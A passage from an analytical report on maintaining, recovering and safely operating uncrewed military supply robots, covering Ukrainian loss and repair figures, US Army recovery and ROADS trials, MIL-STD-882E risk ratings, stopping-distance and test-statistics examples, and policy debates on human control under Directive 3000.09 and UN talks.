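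The US Army hasn't settled who will handle faults in these vehicles. In their Modern War Institute article, Dibernardo and Rowland warn that a brigade support battalion can take on a new vehicle more easily than it can cope with unclear responsibility for software troubleshooting, field maintenance and recovery. If a self-driving carrier halts for no visible reason, the cause may be a dirty lens, an old map or a programming error. A soldier can wipe the lens, but a programming error may need the supplier's engineers.

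### One breakdown, from fault to workshop

An operator whose robot gets stuck in mud should stop driving almost at once, because spinning the tracks can break the robot. Fritz told reporters that the motors in some robots burn out after the machine gets stuck.

The operator tries a short reverse and looks for fibre-optic cable around the tracks. Kilometres of discarded drone cable lie on the ground in some sectors, and 24 Канал reports that it often disables robots by winding around their wheels and tracks. Applying more power may tighten the cable instead of freeing the vehicle.

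If the robot still won't move, the operator reports its position, its load and whether anyone is on board. The unit leader can then send another robot to tow it. *A Ukrainian ground robot hauls up to 500 kg* (Vivdych, 2026) describes a robot built to tow other robots as well as carry cargo. Its maker says it has already worked in combat.

Sending a second robot to recover a stuck one risks losing the second robot too. Suppose the stuck robot is worth $12,000 to the workshop, the tow robot cost $20,000, and the recovery has a 60 percent chance of success. The expected gain is $7,200. If the chance of losing the tow robot is 30 percent, the expected loss is $6,000, so the attempt is just worth making. At 40 percent, the expected loss rises to $8,000, and the unit should wait for fog or give up.

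The commander responsible for the soldiers should decide whether to risk them to recover a vehicle, not a mechanic who wants the parts. A deputy brigade commander in the Third Army Corps said in LB.ua's *If there's a chance to replenish supplies at positions* (2026) that the corps will lose several machines to evacuate one wounded soldier, whatever they cost. By the same principle, nobody should die recovering an empty robot. If the robot is carrying a casualty, the decision changes because the soldiers would be rescuing a person.

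People do go out to stuck robots, as the mortar soldiers near Vovchansk did. In *Ukrainian combat robot gets stuck in mud near Russian border*, Mukhina (2026) reports that two local people on bicycles stopped and pulled one out with a rope. Civilians who help may not realise that a drone could be watching the robot.

If the commander abandons the robot, the crew should lock its radio and satellite terminal so that the enemy can't use them, and mark the wreck on the map for the next crew. If the robot is recovered, the workshop may return it to service quickly. A soldier quoted in the League of Ukrainian Canadians' *Inside a Secret Workshop Near Kharkiv, Ukrainian Soldiers Build Robots* said that about 90 percent of a robot's components survive a hit that stops it, and that some robots go back into service the same day.

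### The US Army's search for a recovery robot

The US Army has the same problem with much heavier vehicles. According to DefenseScoop's *Army looking toward autonomous robots to recover its downed vehicles* (2026), Army doctrine is that the crew first tries to free its own vehicle, then a similar vehicle helps, and then the unit sends a specialised recovery team. The team may spend a long time attaching cables and making repairs within reach of the enemy.

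On 17 June 2026 the U.S. Army asked companies how a robot could recover battlefield vehicles with fewer soldiers and without a reliable communications link. Replies were due by 31 July, according to Defence Blog's *U.S. Army wants robots to recover battlefield vehicles* (2026). The Army requested only information, so a purchase is not close. It is willing to modify a vehicle it already owns.

Attaching the cable is probably the hardest part to automate. The robot has to find a strong towing point, which may be under mud, and attach the cable without human help. Ukrainian crews have used robots with nets and hooks to drag away disabled robots and drones, but those loads are light. By a common rule of thumb, freeing a vehicle sunk to its wheels takes a pull equal to its weight, so a 10-tonne truck needs 10 tonnes of pull. A half-tonne robot driving on mud can't pull half a tonne. It would need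 a winch and something solid to anchor to, or the Army would need a much heavier robot.

The Army could make recovery easier by fitting each new supply vehicle with a large towing loop that a simple hook can catch. This would cost little and help soldiers too.

### What two to five losses a day mean

The head of Tencore, a robot manufacturer, gave the second-hand report of a brigade losing two to five robots a day in late 2025. Andrei Kushniarou of the Da Vinci Wolves gives a lower figure in LB.ua's *UGVs under the spotlight* (2026). He says a brigade can't keep its deliveries more or less normal without losing at least one supply robot a day, and he considers 30 losses a month a good outcome. Low losses may therefore mean that a brigade isn't sending its robots out.

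The table uses the price range of $10,000 to $30,000 given by Small Wars Journal and Militarnyi's delivery time of four to eight months.

| Losses per day | Losses in 30 days | Monthly cost of replacements | Robots that must be on order at any time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | $0.3 to 0.9 million | 120 to 240 |
| 2 | 60 | $0.6 to 1.8 million | 240 to 480 |
| 5 | 150 | $1.5 to 4.5 million | 600 to 1,200 |

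A brigade that lost five robots a day would lose 1,825 in a year. Tencore delivered just over 2,000 to the whole army in 2025, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukrainian company Tencore has delivered over 2,000 ground drones to troops* (2025). All of Ukraine's manufacturers together delivered 15,000 that year, enough to replace the losses of 20 brigades at two a day or 8 brigades at five a day. If each of Ukraine's roughly 100 brigades lost one robot a day, the army would need 36,500 a year, which is within the 2026 target of 50,000.

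Deliveries fell far short of that pace in early 2026, partly because a tax exemption had expired. Kushniarou knew of brigades that received two to five robots in four or five months, which would last less than a week at one loss a day. The shortage can't have been so severe everywhere, because the number of missions nearly doubled between January and May. Some units had stocks, and others bought robots with donations or with the points they earned from missions.

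Repair reduces the number of new robots a unit needs, but by less than the 90 percent figure suggests. The Da Vinci Wolves sometimes need two or three donor robots to rebuild one. Suppose a brigade loses 60 robots in a month and tows back 30. With two donors per repair, every three wrecks make one working robot, so the brigade gets 10 back and still needs 50 new ones. If each wreck had lost a random tenth of its parts, the 30 wrecks could in theory make up to 27 robots. The gap is probably because the same few parts fail in most wrecks. If so, a box of those parts, such as motors, could be worth more to the workshop than several new robots.

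### Common parts and the "zoo"

Bidochko says common standards have let more than 200 Ukrainian makers supply what increasingly works as a single fleet. That description fits the software that plans and records missions better than it fits the machines. Soldiers told Euromaidan Press that nearly 200 models are in use, and they call the mixture a "zoo". Fritz recalls one robot that took almost every size of wrench to dismantle.

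A unit with more models of robot has to keep more spares. Suppose a unit has 30 identical robots and replaces an average of nine motors a month. To have a 95 percent chance of not running out, it needs 14 in stock. If it instead has ten models, three of each, and the motors aren't interchangeable, it needs 30 spares, three per model, to be as sure of not running out of any given type.

The 93rd Brigade has dealt with this by designing its own control board and installing it in every model it uses. Mechanics therefore have one set of electronics to learn, though the motors and tracks still differ. The brigade also limits itself to ten models and relies mainly on two.

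Kushniarou pointed out that relying on one or two makers has its own risks, because a Russian missile may hit the factory or parts may fail to arrive from China. The defence ministry tried to limit those risks in August 2026, in its first tenders to its own specifications. *For first time, Ukraine is tendering ground robots to ministry-set specifications* (Mukhina, 2026) reports that no maker could take more than half of any class, so each class will have at least two makers. This is a good compromise if the specifications also make batteries, connectors and control boards interchangeable. Otherwise, the rule protects the supply of robots but makes them harder to repair.

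### Training mechanics

Ukraine began training operators long before it gave mechanics the same attention. In September 2026, Viktor Pavlov's ground-robot school was still planning a separate course for repair engineers, according to RBC-Ukraine. Money is one obstacle. Pavlov said certified schools had not yet received the state payments promised for training operators, so his school runs on donations.

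For now, many mechanics learn on the job. The Ukrainian Land Forces' recruitment notice *Master Technician, UGV Repair* opens the job to anyone over 18 with a technical mind. The duties include diagnosing faults, repairing electronics and mechanical parts, and keeping repair records, but experience with cars, drones or electronics helps and is not required. Pavlov has a stricter requirement for engineers, who need experience or a relevant education. A unit can use both by having one experienced engineer find the fault and several newer mechanics change the parts.

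Pavlov lists radio technicians, network engineers, fitters and welders among the many trades a workshop needs. Andrii Fonta, chief engineer of the 93rd Brigade's robot battalion, told LB.ua that it takes thirty people to keep one robotic system working. Those people must each work on many robots, because 25,000 robots would otherwise need 750,000 people. Kushniarou says a brigade's robot company is doing well if 10 percent of its posts are actually filled.

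American soldiers usually learn basic repairs from the team that delivers a vehicle. There are too few of the new robotics technicians to run every brigade's workshop, so the Army would need to train its existing mechanics, who already know about wheels and suspension, on batteries, sensors and software faults.

### Contractors and the right to repair

The maker's staff often help when new vehicles arrive. Colonel Justin Pritchard, who commands an engineer brigade that tested self-driving vehicles in Texas, said that new technology needs extra training and support from industry. Connery (2026) reports in *Innovating warfighting* that Pritchard said one of the real challenges is how to "troubleshoot, maintain and replace" systems lost in combat.

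This help works well on a training ground. In combat, a commander can't send a company's engineer to a dugout as they could a soldier, and the company may withdraw its staff if the danger grows. Jamming may also have cut the link that remote support needs. 24 Канал reports that vehicles sent back to the factory wait several weeks for service. Severin's company replaces Ravlyk wheels free of charge so that units can have them in a week instead of a month, but even a week is a long time for a brigade that loses a robot every day.

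Soldiers therefore want to repair and modify vehicles themselves, which requires manuals, diagnostic software and permission to open the electronics. Manufacturers have reasons to refuse. They earn money from servicing, they don't want competitors to copy their designs, and they don't want to be blamed when a modified vehicle hurts someone. In April 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the US Army to seek right-to-repair terms in its contracts. Congress considered writing such a right into law through its defence act, but dropped the proposals before passing the act that December.

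In Ukraine, units modify almost every robot they receive, and the best manufacturers learn from those units. The 25th Airborne Brigade's robot company reports problems directly to manufacturers, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s 25th Airborne Brigade moves ground robots from testing to combat* (2026). The robots supplied in 2025 came without Starlink, and many would have been useless if locked control systems had kept units from adding it.

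The case for letting soldiers modify vehicles freely is weaker for self-driving vehicles. Extra armour makes a vehicle heavier and slower to stop, and the software may still plan for the original weight. A reasonable contract would let soldiers replace any part, read every fault code and fit their own radios, but require a new test after changes to weight, brakes or driving software.

### Do cheap robots need fewer mechanics?

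Some robots don't last long enough to need servicing. Fritz says one may be lost within ten minutes, while the battalion's first TerMIT robots worked from November to the end of March. An army that expects to lose a vehicle within months has little reason to teach anyone how to overhaul it. Bidochko describes Ukraine's robots as "cheap enough to risk, simple enough to repair". On this view, a short lesson in swapping wheels, batteries and circuit boards is enough, and the unit strips more badly damaged robots for parts.

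A low price doesn't make a robot easy to replace. During the shortage in early 2026, brigades had to keep cheap robots going because no others were coming. Cheap robots also tend to come from many small makers, so a mechanic may face a dozen wiring layouts, and each robot needs a refit before it can work. Kushniarou thinks a mixed fleet requires highly skilled specialists.

The reply is more convincing for Ukraine's present fleet. Low prices reduce the need to train mechanics in overhauls, but not in fault-finding, batteries or radios, which take up much of a workshop's time. An army that bought two simple models with the same battery and control board could train its mechanics much faster, if it also kept enough new robots in stock to cover the months between order and delivery.

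## Preventing accidents

Mechanics, loaders and soldiers who leave a dugout to meet a supply robot all work within reach of a heavy machine that has no driver to look around before it moves. Before the US military issues a vehicle, engineers list the ways it could hurt someone and add safeguards, and a named official accepts the remaining risk. This method is better suited to brake failures and rollovers than to errors by software that has to recognise a person in long grass.

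### What can go wrong

The Department of Defense's *Unmanned System Safety Engineering Precepts Guide for DoD Acquisition* (2021) gives five example accidents. Three involve weapons, and the other two are collisions and vehicles that behave abnormally. On a supply run, those two could happen in several ways:

| Hazard | Example | Possible safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Unexpected movement | A delayed command arrives while a mechanic is clearing cable from the tracks | A switch on the vehicle that cuts power to the motors |
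| Missed person | The software doesn't recognise a soldier lying in grass or crouching behind a wall | Low speed and a thermal camera near occupied positions |
| Rollover | A top-heavy load tips the vehicle onto someone walking beside it | A limit on load height, and nobody on the downhill side |
| Late stop | A loaded truck needs more room to brake than the software expects | Speed limits based on the loaded weight |
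| Wrong vehicle selected | A soldier supervising several carriers sends one forward while people are unloading it | A screen that shows the chosen carrier's camera view before it moves |
| Tampering with the link | An enemy sends false commands | Coded commands that the vehicle can check |

The hardest accidents to prevent are probably those where the vehicle fails to detect a person, because front-line soldiers spend so much time lying down or in cover. Software that has learned to drive through tall grass may also drive over a soldier lying in it. A thermal camera helps, but the cloaks that hide soldiers' body heat from drones also hide it from the vehicle.

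Operators are most likely to command the wrong vehicle when one hands control of a vehicle to another. Each may think the other is in control, or both may send commands. The Department of Defense guide recommends that one operator keep active control throughout the handover, and that operators check a vehicle's state before giving it a task.

The guide also lists enemy control of vehicles as a concern. Encrypting the commands is not enough to prevent this, because an enemy could record an encrypted "forward" command and send it again later. If each command carries a new number, the vehicle can reject any command whose number it has already received.

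Civilians are harder to protect than soldiers because a unit can brief its own troops about a vehicle's route and stop button, but a villager may approach it out of curiosity or to help.

### Few public accident records

There is little public evidence of accidents with military ground robots, and much of it is anecdotal. In The Robot Report, Chad Kessens of the US Army Research Laboratory recalled a soldier who left his vehicle to rescue an overturned robot because he valued it so much. Kessens, who called this "a story I never want to hear again," began developing software to help robots right themselves. The soldiers who pushed a stuck evacuation robot out of a crater near Vovchansk took a similar risk.

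Neither account mentions an injury. They suggest that a rollover can endanger people well away from the robot, but they can't show how often that happens.

The lack of accident records does not show that these vehicles are safe. Ukraine's mission log includes only successful trips, and a crew that loses a robot under fire may never learn whether a drone or a steering mistake caused the loss. An army may also file a robot's collision under ordinary vehicle accidents, where a search for robot accidents would miss it. American trials have mostly kept a soldier in the cab or nearby to prevent accidents.

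The Department of Defense standard *System Safety* (2012), known as MIL-STD-882E, requires the office that manages a vehicle to support investigations of the two most serious classes of accident. The office must analyse which hazards contributed and recommend changes to the equipment. Calculating a rate for these accidents would also require the Army to publish how many trips its driverless vehicles make and how many of those trips pass close to people.

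### How an army approves a driverless vehicle

MIL-STD-882E covers all US military equipment. Its central tool is a table that combines how bad an accident would be with how likely it is.

| Likelihood | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
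| Remote | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

A catastrophic accident could kill or totally disable someone, or cost at least $10 million. A critical one could cause permanent partial disability, put at least three people in hospital or cost at least $1 million. A marginal injury keeps someone off work for at least one day, and a negligible one causes no lost workdays.

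Engineers rate each hazard, choose safeguards, check that they work and rate the hazard again. An official must then accept the remaining risk before the vehicle exposes anyone to it, including people at tests. One vehicle may therefore need several acceptances before soldiers use it in the field. The policy of accepting risk before exposure dates from March 2007, according to a briefing from the NDIA, an American defence-industry association.

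Under the standard, a separate Pentagon instruction determines which official can accept a risk. For serious and high risks, a representative of the vehicle's future users must also formally agree. This gives users a chance to object before an office far from the front accepts a risk on their behalf.

### One hazard from rating to signature

Suppose an army buys 100 self-driving carriers, and each makes 500 deliveries in its lifetime. The hazard is that a carrier runs over a soldier lying near the delivery point. Its severity is catastrophic, because the soldier could die.

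Suppose someone lies in the carrier's path on one delivery in 100, the software misses that person one time in 20, and half of the people it misses fail to get out of the way:

**1/100 × 1/20 × 1/2 = 1 accident in 4,000 deliveries**

Over 50,000 deliveries, the fleet would run over about a dozen soldiers. Under the standard, accidents that "will occur several times" in a fleet count as occasional, so the risk is high.

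The standard ranks safeguards by how effective they are. For this hazard, they might be:

1. **Remove the hazard.** The carrier stops 100 m short of any occupied position. This protects soldiers from the carrier, but they then have to fetch the load in the open, where drones can attack them.
2. **Change the design.** The carrier slows to walking pace for the last 100 m.
3. **Add a protective device.** A thermal camera looks for people, and a pressure-sensitive bumper cuts the motors on contact.
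4. **Add a warning.** The carrier sends a message to the soldiers' radios. A horn or flashing light would give away the position.
5. **Use procedures and training.** Soldiers keep off a marked approach lane.

The standard says engineers should avoid relying only on training or warnings to control catastrophic or critical hazards, and they can't record a hazard as eliminated on that basis. A tired soldier may forget where the lane is, and a newcomer may never have heard of it.

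The army rejects the first option and adopts the others. If the carrier now misses one person in 200, and only one in ten of those fails to get away, the estimate falls to one accident in 200,000 deliveries. This gives the whole fleet about a 22 percent chance of at least one accident. That rate per delivery is still above the one-in-a-million level that the standard generally calls improbable, so the likelihood is remote and the risk is serious. An official must still accept the risk, and the users must agree.

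The rating depends heavily on how the programme defines likelihood. Before the safeguards, each carrier had about a 12 percent chance of running someone over in its lifetime. Under the standard's description for a single vehicle, that could count as remote ("unlikely, but possible"), which would make the original risk serious instead of high.

The categories can also hide large improvements. A briefing published by the NDIA gives the range for "remote" in the previous version of the standard as one in a thousand to one in a million. If engineers applied that range to each delivery, both estimates above would be remote, and a fiftyfold improvement would leave the rating unchanged. According to the briefing, a committee chose the numbers, and one in a million, which came from munitions work, "seemed 'unapproachable'". An official should therefore see the estimates and their assumptions as well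 as the rating.

### Software without a known failure rate

The least reliable number in the example is how often the software misses a person. Past data can't establish how often a software function will fail, so the Department of Defense standard bases the amount of checking on how severe an accident would be and how much control the software has.

If the software could kill someone, engineers must analyse its requirements, architecture, design and code, and test it in depth, both when nobody can intervene and when a supervisor or safety device has time to do so. Adding a soldier who watches a screen therefore doesn't excuse the supplier from any of this work. If the work is incomplete, the programme must record the software's contribution as a high risk, and the programme manager must either pay for the analysis or seek acceptance of that risk.

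Reading the code is less useful for software that learned to drive from recordings, because much of its behaviour comes from that training rather than from the code. The Pentagon's 2021 guide suggests surrounding such software with "deterministic checkpoints", simple programs or human approvals that limit what it can do. For example, a separate speed limiter could hold the carrier to 5 km/h near a dugout whatever the driving software commands. Engineers can test the limiter thoroughly even if they can't fully explain the driving software.

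The guide also recommends that someone validate newly learned behaviour before a vehicle uses it. Otherwise, a carrier that changed how it recognised people after each trip would be operating in a way that the official had not approved.

MIL-STD-882E provides a process but few ready-made safeguards. *Leveraging ISO 26262-2018 to Support MIL-STD-882E Compliance* (2025) proposes using a car-industry safety standard to help supply more. This is sensible for brakes and steering, but a car standard is less likely to cover soldiers hiding in grass.

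### Emergency stops, speed limits and safety drivers

The simplest emergency stop is a button on the vehicle that cuts power to the motors and applies the brakes. Clearpath Robotics, a maker of ground robots, says that pressing this button is the only acceptable way for people to interact with a vehicle in autonomous operation. But someone has to be close enough to press it. A radio stop button works from further away, but only while the radio link works. Engineers can add a signal that the controller repeats several times a second, so that the vehicle stops automatically if the signal disappears.

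Speed limits give every other safeguard more time to work. The distance a vehicle needs to stop is:

**stopping distance = speed × delay + speed² ÷ (2 × braking rate)**

The table assumes a half-second delay and a braking rate of 2.5 metres per second squared, which is plausible for a heavy vehicle on loose ground.

| Speed | Distance before braking starts | Braking distance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
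| 10 km/h | 1.4 m | 1.5 m | 3 m |
| 20 km/h | 2.8 m | 6.2 m | 9 m |
| 40 km/h | 5.6 m | 24.7 m | 30 m |

Doubling the speed from 20 to 40 km/h more than triples the stopping distance. If the sensors cannot recognise a person lying down until the vehicle is 15 m away, it must stay below about 27 km/h to stop in time, even with no safety margin.

Weight affects stopping distance most when the brakes are already at their limit. If the load doubles the truck's total weight, the same braking force takes twice the distance to stop it, and the total stopping distance at 40 km/h rises to about 55 m. The trucks in the earlier convoy example were about 32 m apart. If the truck ahead hit a mine and stopped instantly, the lighter truck would just be able to stop in time, but the heavier truck would crash into the one ahead.

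An exclusion distance keeps people far enough away for the vehicle to stop before it reaches them. At 15 km/h, with one second for a supervisor to react and the same delay and brakes as above, a vehicle travels nearly 10 m before stopping. A unit might increase that to 25 m to allow for mistakes and slopes. The crew has to come closer to unload, so it needs another rule for deliveries, such as approaching only after the motors are off.

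A safety driver sits in a self-driving vehicle and takes over when it makes a mistake. DVIDS's *Autonomous Vehicles Showcase U.S. Army Innovation at Native Fury 2024* describes an Army convoy on Saudi highways in which the driver could switch a truck between manual and robotic driving. In manual mode, the truck had blind-spot and lane-departure warnings.

Like the supervisors described earlier, safety drivers may stop paying attention when the vehicle seldom fails. A small supply robot has no seat for a safety driver, so someone walking beside it with a stop button can do a similar job, but this puts that person closest to the hazard.

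### Why stopping may be unsafe under fire

The Department of Defense guide defines a safe state as one that poses an acceptable risk in a given mode and environment. An armed weapon, for example, can be in a safe state when engaging a target but not during transport. Whether a stationary supply vehicle is safe also depends on where it is. On a training range, stopping usually causes a delay of a few minutes. Near the front, it makes the vehicle a stationary target for drone pilots. If the emergency stop triggers when the radio fails, an enemy can also halt the vehicle by jamming its radio.

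Suppose a carrier takes a casualty across 5 km of exposed ground and stops once every kilometre for a possible obstacle. At each stop, the operator needs three minutes to check the picture and clear the carrier to continue. If the stationary carrier has a 1 in 200 chance of being hit each minute, the 15 minutes of stops add about a 7 percent chance of a hit. If one in 1,000 of those possible obstacles is a person, a carrier that never stops has about a 0.5 percent chance of running someone over.

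On these invented numbers, continuing is less dangerous overall, but it moves risk from the casualty to someone outside who may not know the carrier is coming. Slowing down is often a better compromise because it keeps the vehicle moving and gives that person time to get away. Better detection would reduce both risks. The National Academies' 2002 report *Technology Development for Army Unmanned Ground Vehicles* concluded that driverless vehicles of the kind that could carry supplies had to be more reliable than crewed ones.

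An army could approve separate settings for training and combat, as it can for lost-link behaviour. But a carrier could then return to base with its combat setting still on and fail to stop for a mechanic. Operators would need to check the setting at the gate, and a separate speed limiter could protect people if an operator forgot.

### Driverless cars at Fort Benning and Fort Hood

Approval can proceed in stages, as in the US Army's Robotic Operation for Autonomous Delivery and Sustainment (ROADS) challenge. The Army is now testing commercial self-driving vehicles at Fort Benning, Georgia, and Fort Hood, Texas. Five teams reached this stage: Applied Intuition, Forterra with May Mobility, Perrone Robotics, Overland AI with Gatik, and Bot Auto.

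The Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office, is running a contest with the Army for autonomous vehicles for everyday transport on base. According to its call for proposals, *Robotic Operation for Autonomous Delivery and Sustainment (ROADS)*, most of the 150,000 vehicles the military now uses for this purpose sit idle for 22 or 23 hours a day. The office wants fewer vehicles, lower costs and fewer accidents. It offers $30 million in prizes and asks for vehicles that can use paved and well-kept unpaved roads, with remote driving available for unusual situations.

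*The Army is testing self-driving vehicles at bases in Georgia and Texas* (Nieberg, 2026) describes a staged pilot at Fort Benning, where vehicles arrived on 4 November 2026. For the first few weeks, people drive them around approved routes to collect data for the maps. The companies then test the self-driving system through the end of the year. Charles Auer, who heads the pilot there, said that before driverless operations begin, "each vehicle will undergo rigorous testing with a safety driver on board."

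This order limits the risk of each new step. Map errors should show up while a person is still driving, and software errors while someone can still take the wheel. The call for proposals describes a planned pilot of at least three to four months, with the software doing more as the safety case matures. A safety case is the documented argument that a vehicle is safe enough for a particular use.

The final step, removing the safety driver, changes the kind of control people have. Firlej and Taeihagh distinguish direct control, such as the ability to override a machine, from indirect control, which depends on trust in its performance. A safety driver has direct control. Without one, the Army depends much more on its test results, although a remote operator may still be able to help.

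Routes at Fort Benning exclude the airfield, ammunition supply points and tactical compounds. This makes sense because a collision that would be minor in a car park could be catastrophic beside stored ammunition. But the trial will provide no direct evidence about driverless ammunition deliveries from those sites, and soldiers will still have to drive there. Good results on base roads would also be weak evidence of how the vehicles would perform on the last tactical mile, even though Forterra and Overland AI are competing for both kinds of work.

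The Defense Innovation Unit wants companies to reduce safety-critical disengagements, in which the self-driving system hands over control or a person takes over to prevent danger. Counting these is useful because they happen more often than crashes. But companies competing for prizes and later orders have a reason to keep the count low, and a safety driver who waits longer before taking over can make a vehicle look better. The Army could reduce this problem by having its own staff review the video and apply the same definition to every company.

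### What fifty clean runs can show

Suppose a vehicle has a probability *p* of failing on each run. Its chance of completing *n* runs without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Statisticians find the highest failure rate that still leaves a 5 percent chance of such a clean record. For a large number of runs, the answer is close to a simple rule:

**highest plausible failure rate, with 95 percent confidence = 3 ÷ number of clean runs**

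This rule gives the limit of about 6 percent stated earlier for fifty failure-free runs by the 82nd Airborne's carriers. One failure in the fifty would raise the limit to about 9 percent.

| Clean runs | Failure rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 50 | 6 percent |
| 300 | 1 percent |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 3 million | 1 in a million |

No army can demonstrate a one-in-a-million risk per trip with an ordinary trial. At the pace of October 2026, all of Ukraine's units together would take about eight years to complete the 3 million missions such a trial would need.

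The same limit applies to ROADS. Fort Benning plans to bring in six vehicles from three companies. If one company runs two vehicles for 25 working days, and each makes 20 trips a day, it would complete 1,000 trips. Even with no failures, the true failure rate could be as high as one in 333 trips, or about one every eight working days for the pair. Pooling the companies' results would not solve this, because one company's good record is not evidence about another company's software.

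The rule also assumes that the runs are independent and resemble the vehicle's future work. A thousand dry daytime trips may provide little evidence of how it will perform in fog, and a software update can make earlier results less relevant.

Engineers can learn more by directly testing the most dangerous moment, when a person is lying in the vehicle's path, instead of waiting for it to happen in use. In the worked example, the army assumed that its improved carrier missed one person in 200. To test this, it could place heated dummies in grass, behind walls and under camouflage, then drive the carrier toward them 600 times. If the carrier detected the dummy every time, the army would have reasonable support for the assumed miss rate after a few weeks of work.

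## Human control: which decisions people must keep

An official who accepts a vehicle's remaining risk allows soldiers to use it but does not decide which choices they may leave to it on a particular trip. American policy covers that question in detail only for weapons, so for a supply vehicle, the commander has to settle most of it in orders.

### Directive 3000.09 and the unarmed truck

The main American policy is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), known as Directive 3000.09. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that can select and attack targets by itself once someone has activated it. Designers must let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The weapon must stay within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must break off the attack or request more input from the operator. A change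 in how the system operates, for example through machine learning, requires new tests (Congressional Research Service, 2026).

Many autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before troops receive them. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times. The third official is the under secretary for research before development and the under secretary for acquisition before troops receive the weapons.

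None of this applies to an unarmed vehicle, however much of the driving its software does, because the directive excludes "unarmed platforms". In an annotated copy, CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, points out that the previous version referred to "manned and unmanned platforms", while the new one refers to "armed platforms". CNAS gives an unarmed surveillance drone as an example of what the policy doesn't cover. A truck full of mortar ammunition should be outside the policy too, because the truck can't fire its cargo.

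An autonomous supply truck has to go through the safety process for military equipment, and the law of war applies to how soldiers use it. The Pentagon's five principles for AI, adopted in 2020, are not limited to weapons. Under one, staff remain responsible for the AI they use. Another requires that people can switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways, which is difficult when jamming has cut the link to the vehicle. None of these rules specifies which driving decisions a person must make.

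Firlej and Taeihagh found that US federal transport guidance no longer assumed that a self-driving civilian vehicle needs human control, although some states required safety drivers. A self-driving military supply truck does the same job as those vehicles, but it may come under fire.

The rules change when the same chassis carries a gun, and how much they change depends on what the gun can do by itself.

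| Vehicle | Does the directive apply? | Senior review? |
|---|---|---|
| Unarmed truck, with or without self-driving | No | No |
| Gun with software that tracks targets a soldier has picked | Yes | No |
| Gun that picks and shoots incoming drones while an operator can stop it | Yes | No, if it only defends the vehicle against equipment |
| Gun that picks human targets, or that nobody can stop | Yes | Yes, twice |

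Of these, a supply vehicle is most likely to carry the drone-shooting gun. The gun's exemption from the full senior review depends on an operator who can intervene, and jamming may cut the operator off just as a drone arrives. An army that wanted the gun to keep firing without an operator would apparently need that review. Otherwise, the gun would have to switch off during the attack. An automatic jammer would avoid this problem because the directive exempts non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment from the senior review.

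The deputy defense secretary can waive the review for an urgent military need. Congress now requires notice within 30 days of a waiver, including the reasons and expected duration, according to *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, a summary in AGORA, an online collection of AI laws.

### Changes since 2023

The directive's future is uncertain. Human Rights Watch's *US Military’s Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) argues that a Pentagon memo from January "apparently" removed the requirement for human judgment. Later evidence suggests that the directive survived. In June, NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* still referred to a current version in an interview with Michael Horowitz, a former official whose job had been to update it. The memo could still weaken the requirement in practice if officials treat speed as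 more important.

The directive may change. In *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) discusses an order to update the directive within 90 days and argues for revising its definitions rather than starting over.

Congress may also write some of the policy into law. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that a Senate committee approved a defence bill in June that emphasises human judgment and ultimate human responsibility but also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. NOTUS points out that the bill doesn't explain what human judgment would look like. Without an explanation, an officer could follow the law either by studying each target for a minute or by approving a list of fifty.

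### The UN talks and their wording

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva for years under a UN convention on conventional weapons. The latest round ended on 21 November 2026 with a pledge to develop new rules within two years, but the agreement leaves open whether they will be binding. About 100 countries wanted legally binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to *Killer robots* (2026), a Reuters report in The News International.

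*You cannot hold a machine accountable* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the same result more pessimistically. Russia blocked formal negotiations, so the 128 countries will keep talking until 2028 without a mandate for a treaty. The two accounts are compatible, because experts can start drafting rules even though no government has committed itself to accepting them.

These talks used to centre on the phrase "meaningful human control". By 2025 the UN expert group had switched to "context-appropriate human judgement and control", according to Hepworth and colleagues, who link the change to the failure to agree on what the older phrase meant. The American position probably explains the word "judgement". Firlej and Taeihagh report that US officials found "control" misleading and too restrictive because it suggests a machine that needs constant human input. The US delegation gave the example of an operator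 who reflexively presses a button to approve every strike, and so controls the weapon but exercises hardly any judgement.

The new phrase looks like a compromise, since it keeps both words and lets the amount of human involvement vary with the situation. A gun that shoots down missiles over an empty sea may need less supervision than one in a town. The disadvantage is that each government can decide for itself what a situation requires. The compromise didn't end the dispute, and Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026) describes sharp divisions at the expert group's March session.

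The talks are about weapons, so even a binding treaty would probably not cover unarmed supply vehicles. Armies still use the same ideas when they discuss these vehicles, partly because nobody has developed a separate set for them.

### Four conditions for meaningful human control

Hepworth and colleagues take four common conditions for meaningful human control from earlier work on weapons. Applied to a supply vehicle, they would be:

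1. The operator has enough training and information to understand the vehicle and its surroundings.
2. The operator can intervene and has enough time to do so.
3. Engineers have tested the vehicle well enough that its behaviour is predictable and reliable.
4. Someone is accountable at each stage, from design to retirement.

The second condition requires a stop button and enough time to use it. Suppose a carrier travelling at 15 km/h alerts its supervisor when it is 20 m from a group of people, whom it will reach in about five seconds. If the supervisor is busy with another vehicle and needs eight seconds to understand the alert, they cannot press the button in time. To give them a chance to intervene, the carrier would have to slow to below 9 km/h or raise the alert from further away.

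If meaningful human control requires someone to be able to intervene throughout the trip, an army can't let a self-driving vehicle carry on once jamming cuts its link. A remotely driven robot usually meets this requirement while its link works.

### The case for command

Hepworth and colleagues, three Australian academics and a researcher at RAND Australia, propose an alternative called meaningful human command, in which commanders would direct machines the way Western armies already direct people, through mission command. Under mission command, which goes back to the Prussian army, a leader explains the purpose of a task, the result they want and the risk they will accept, and the subordinate decides how to achieve that result.

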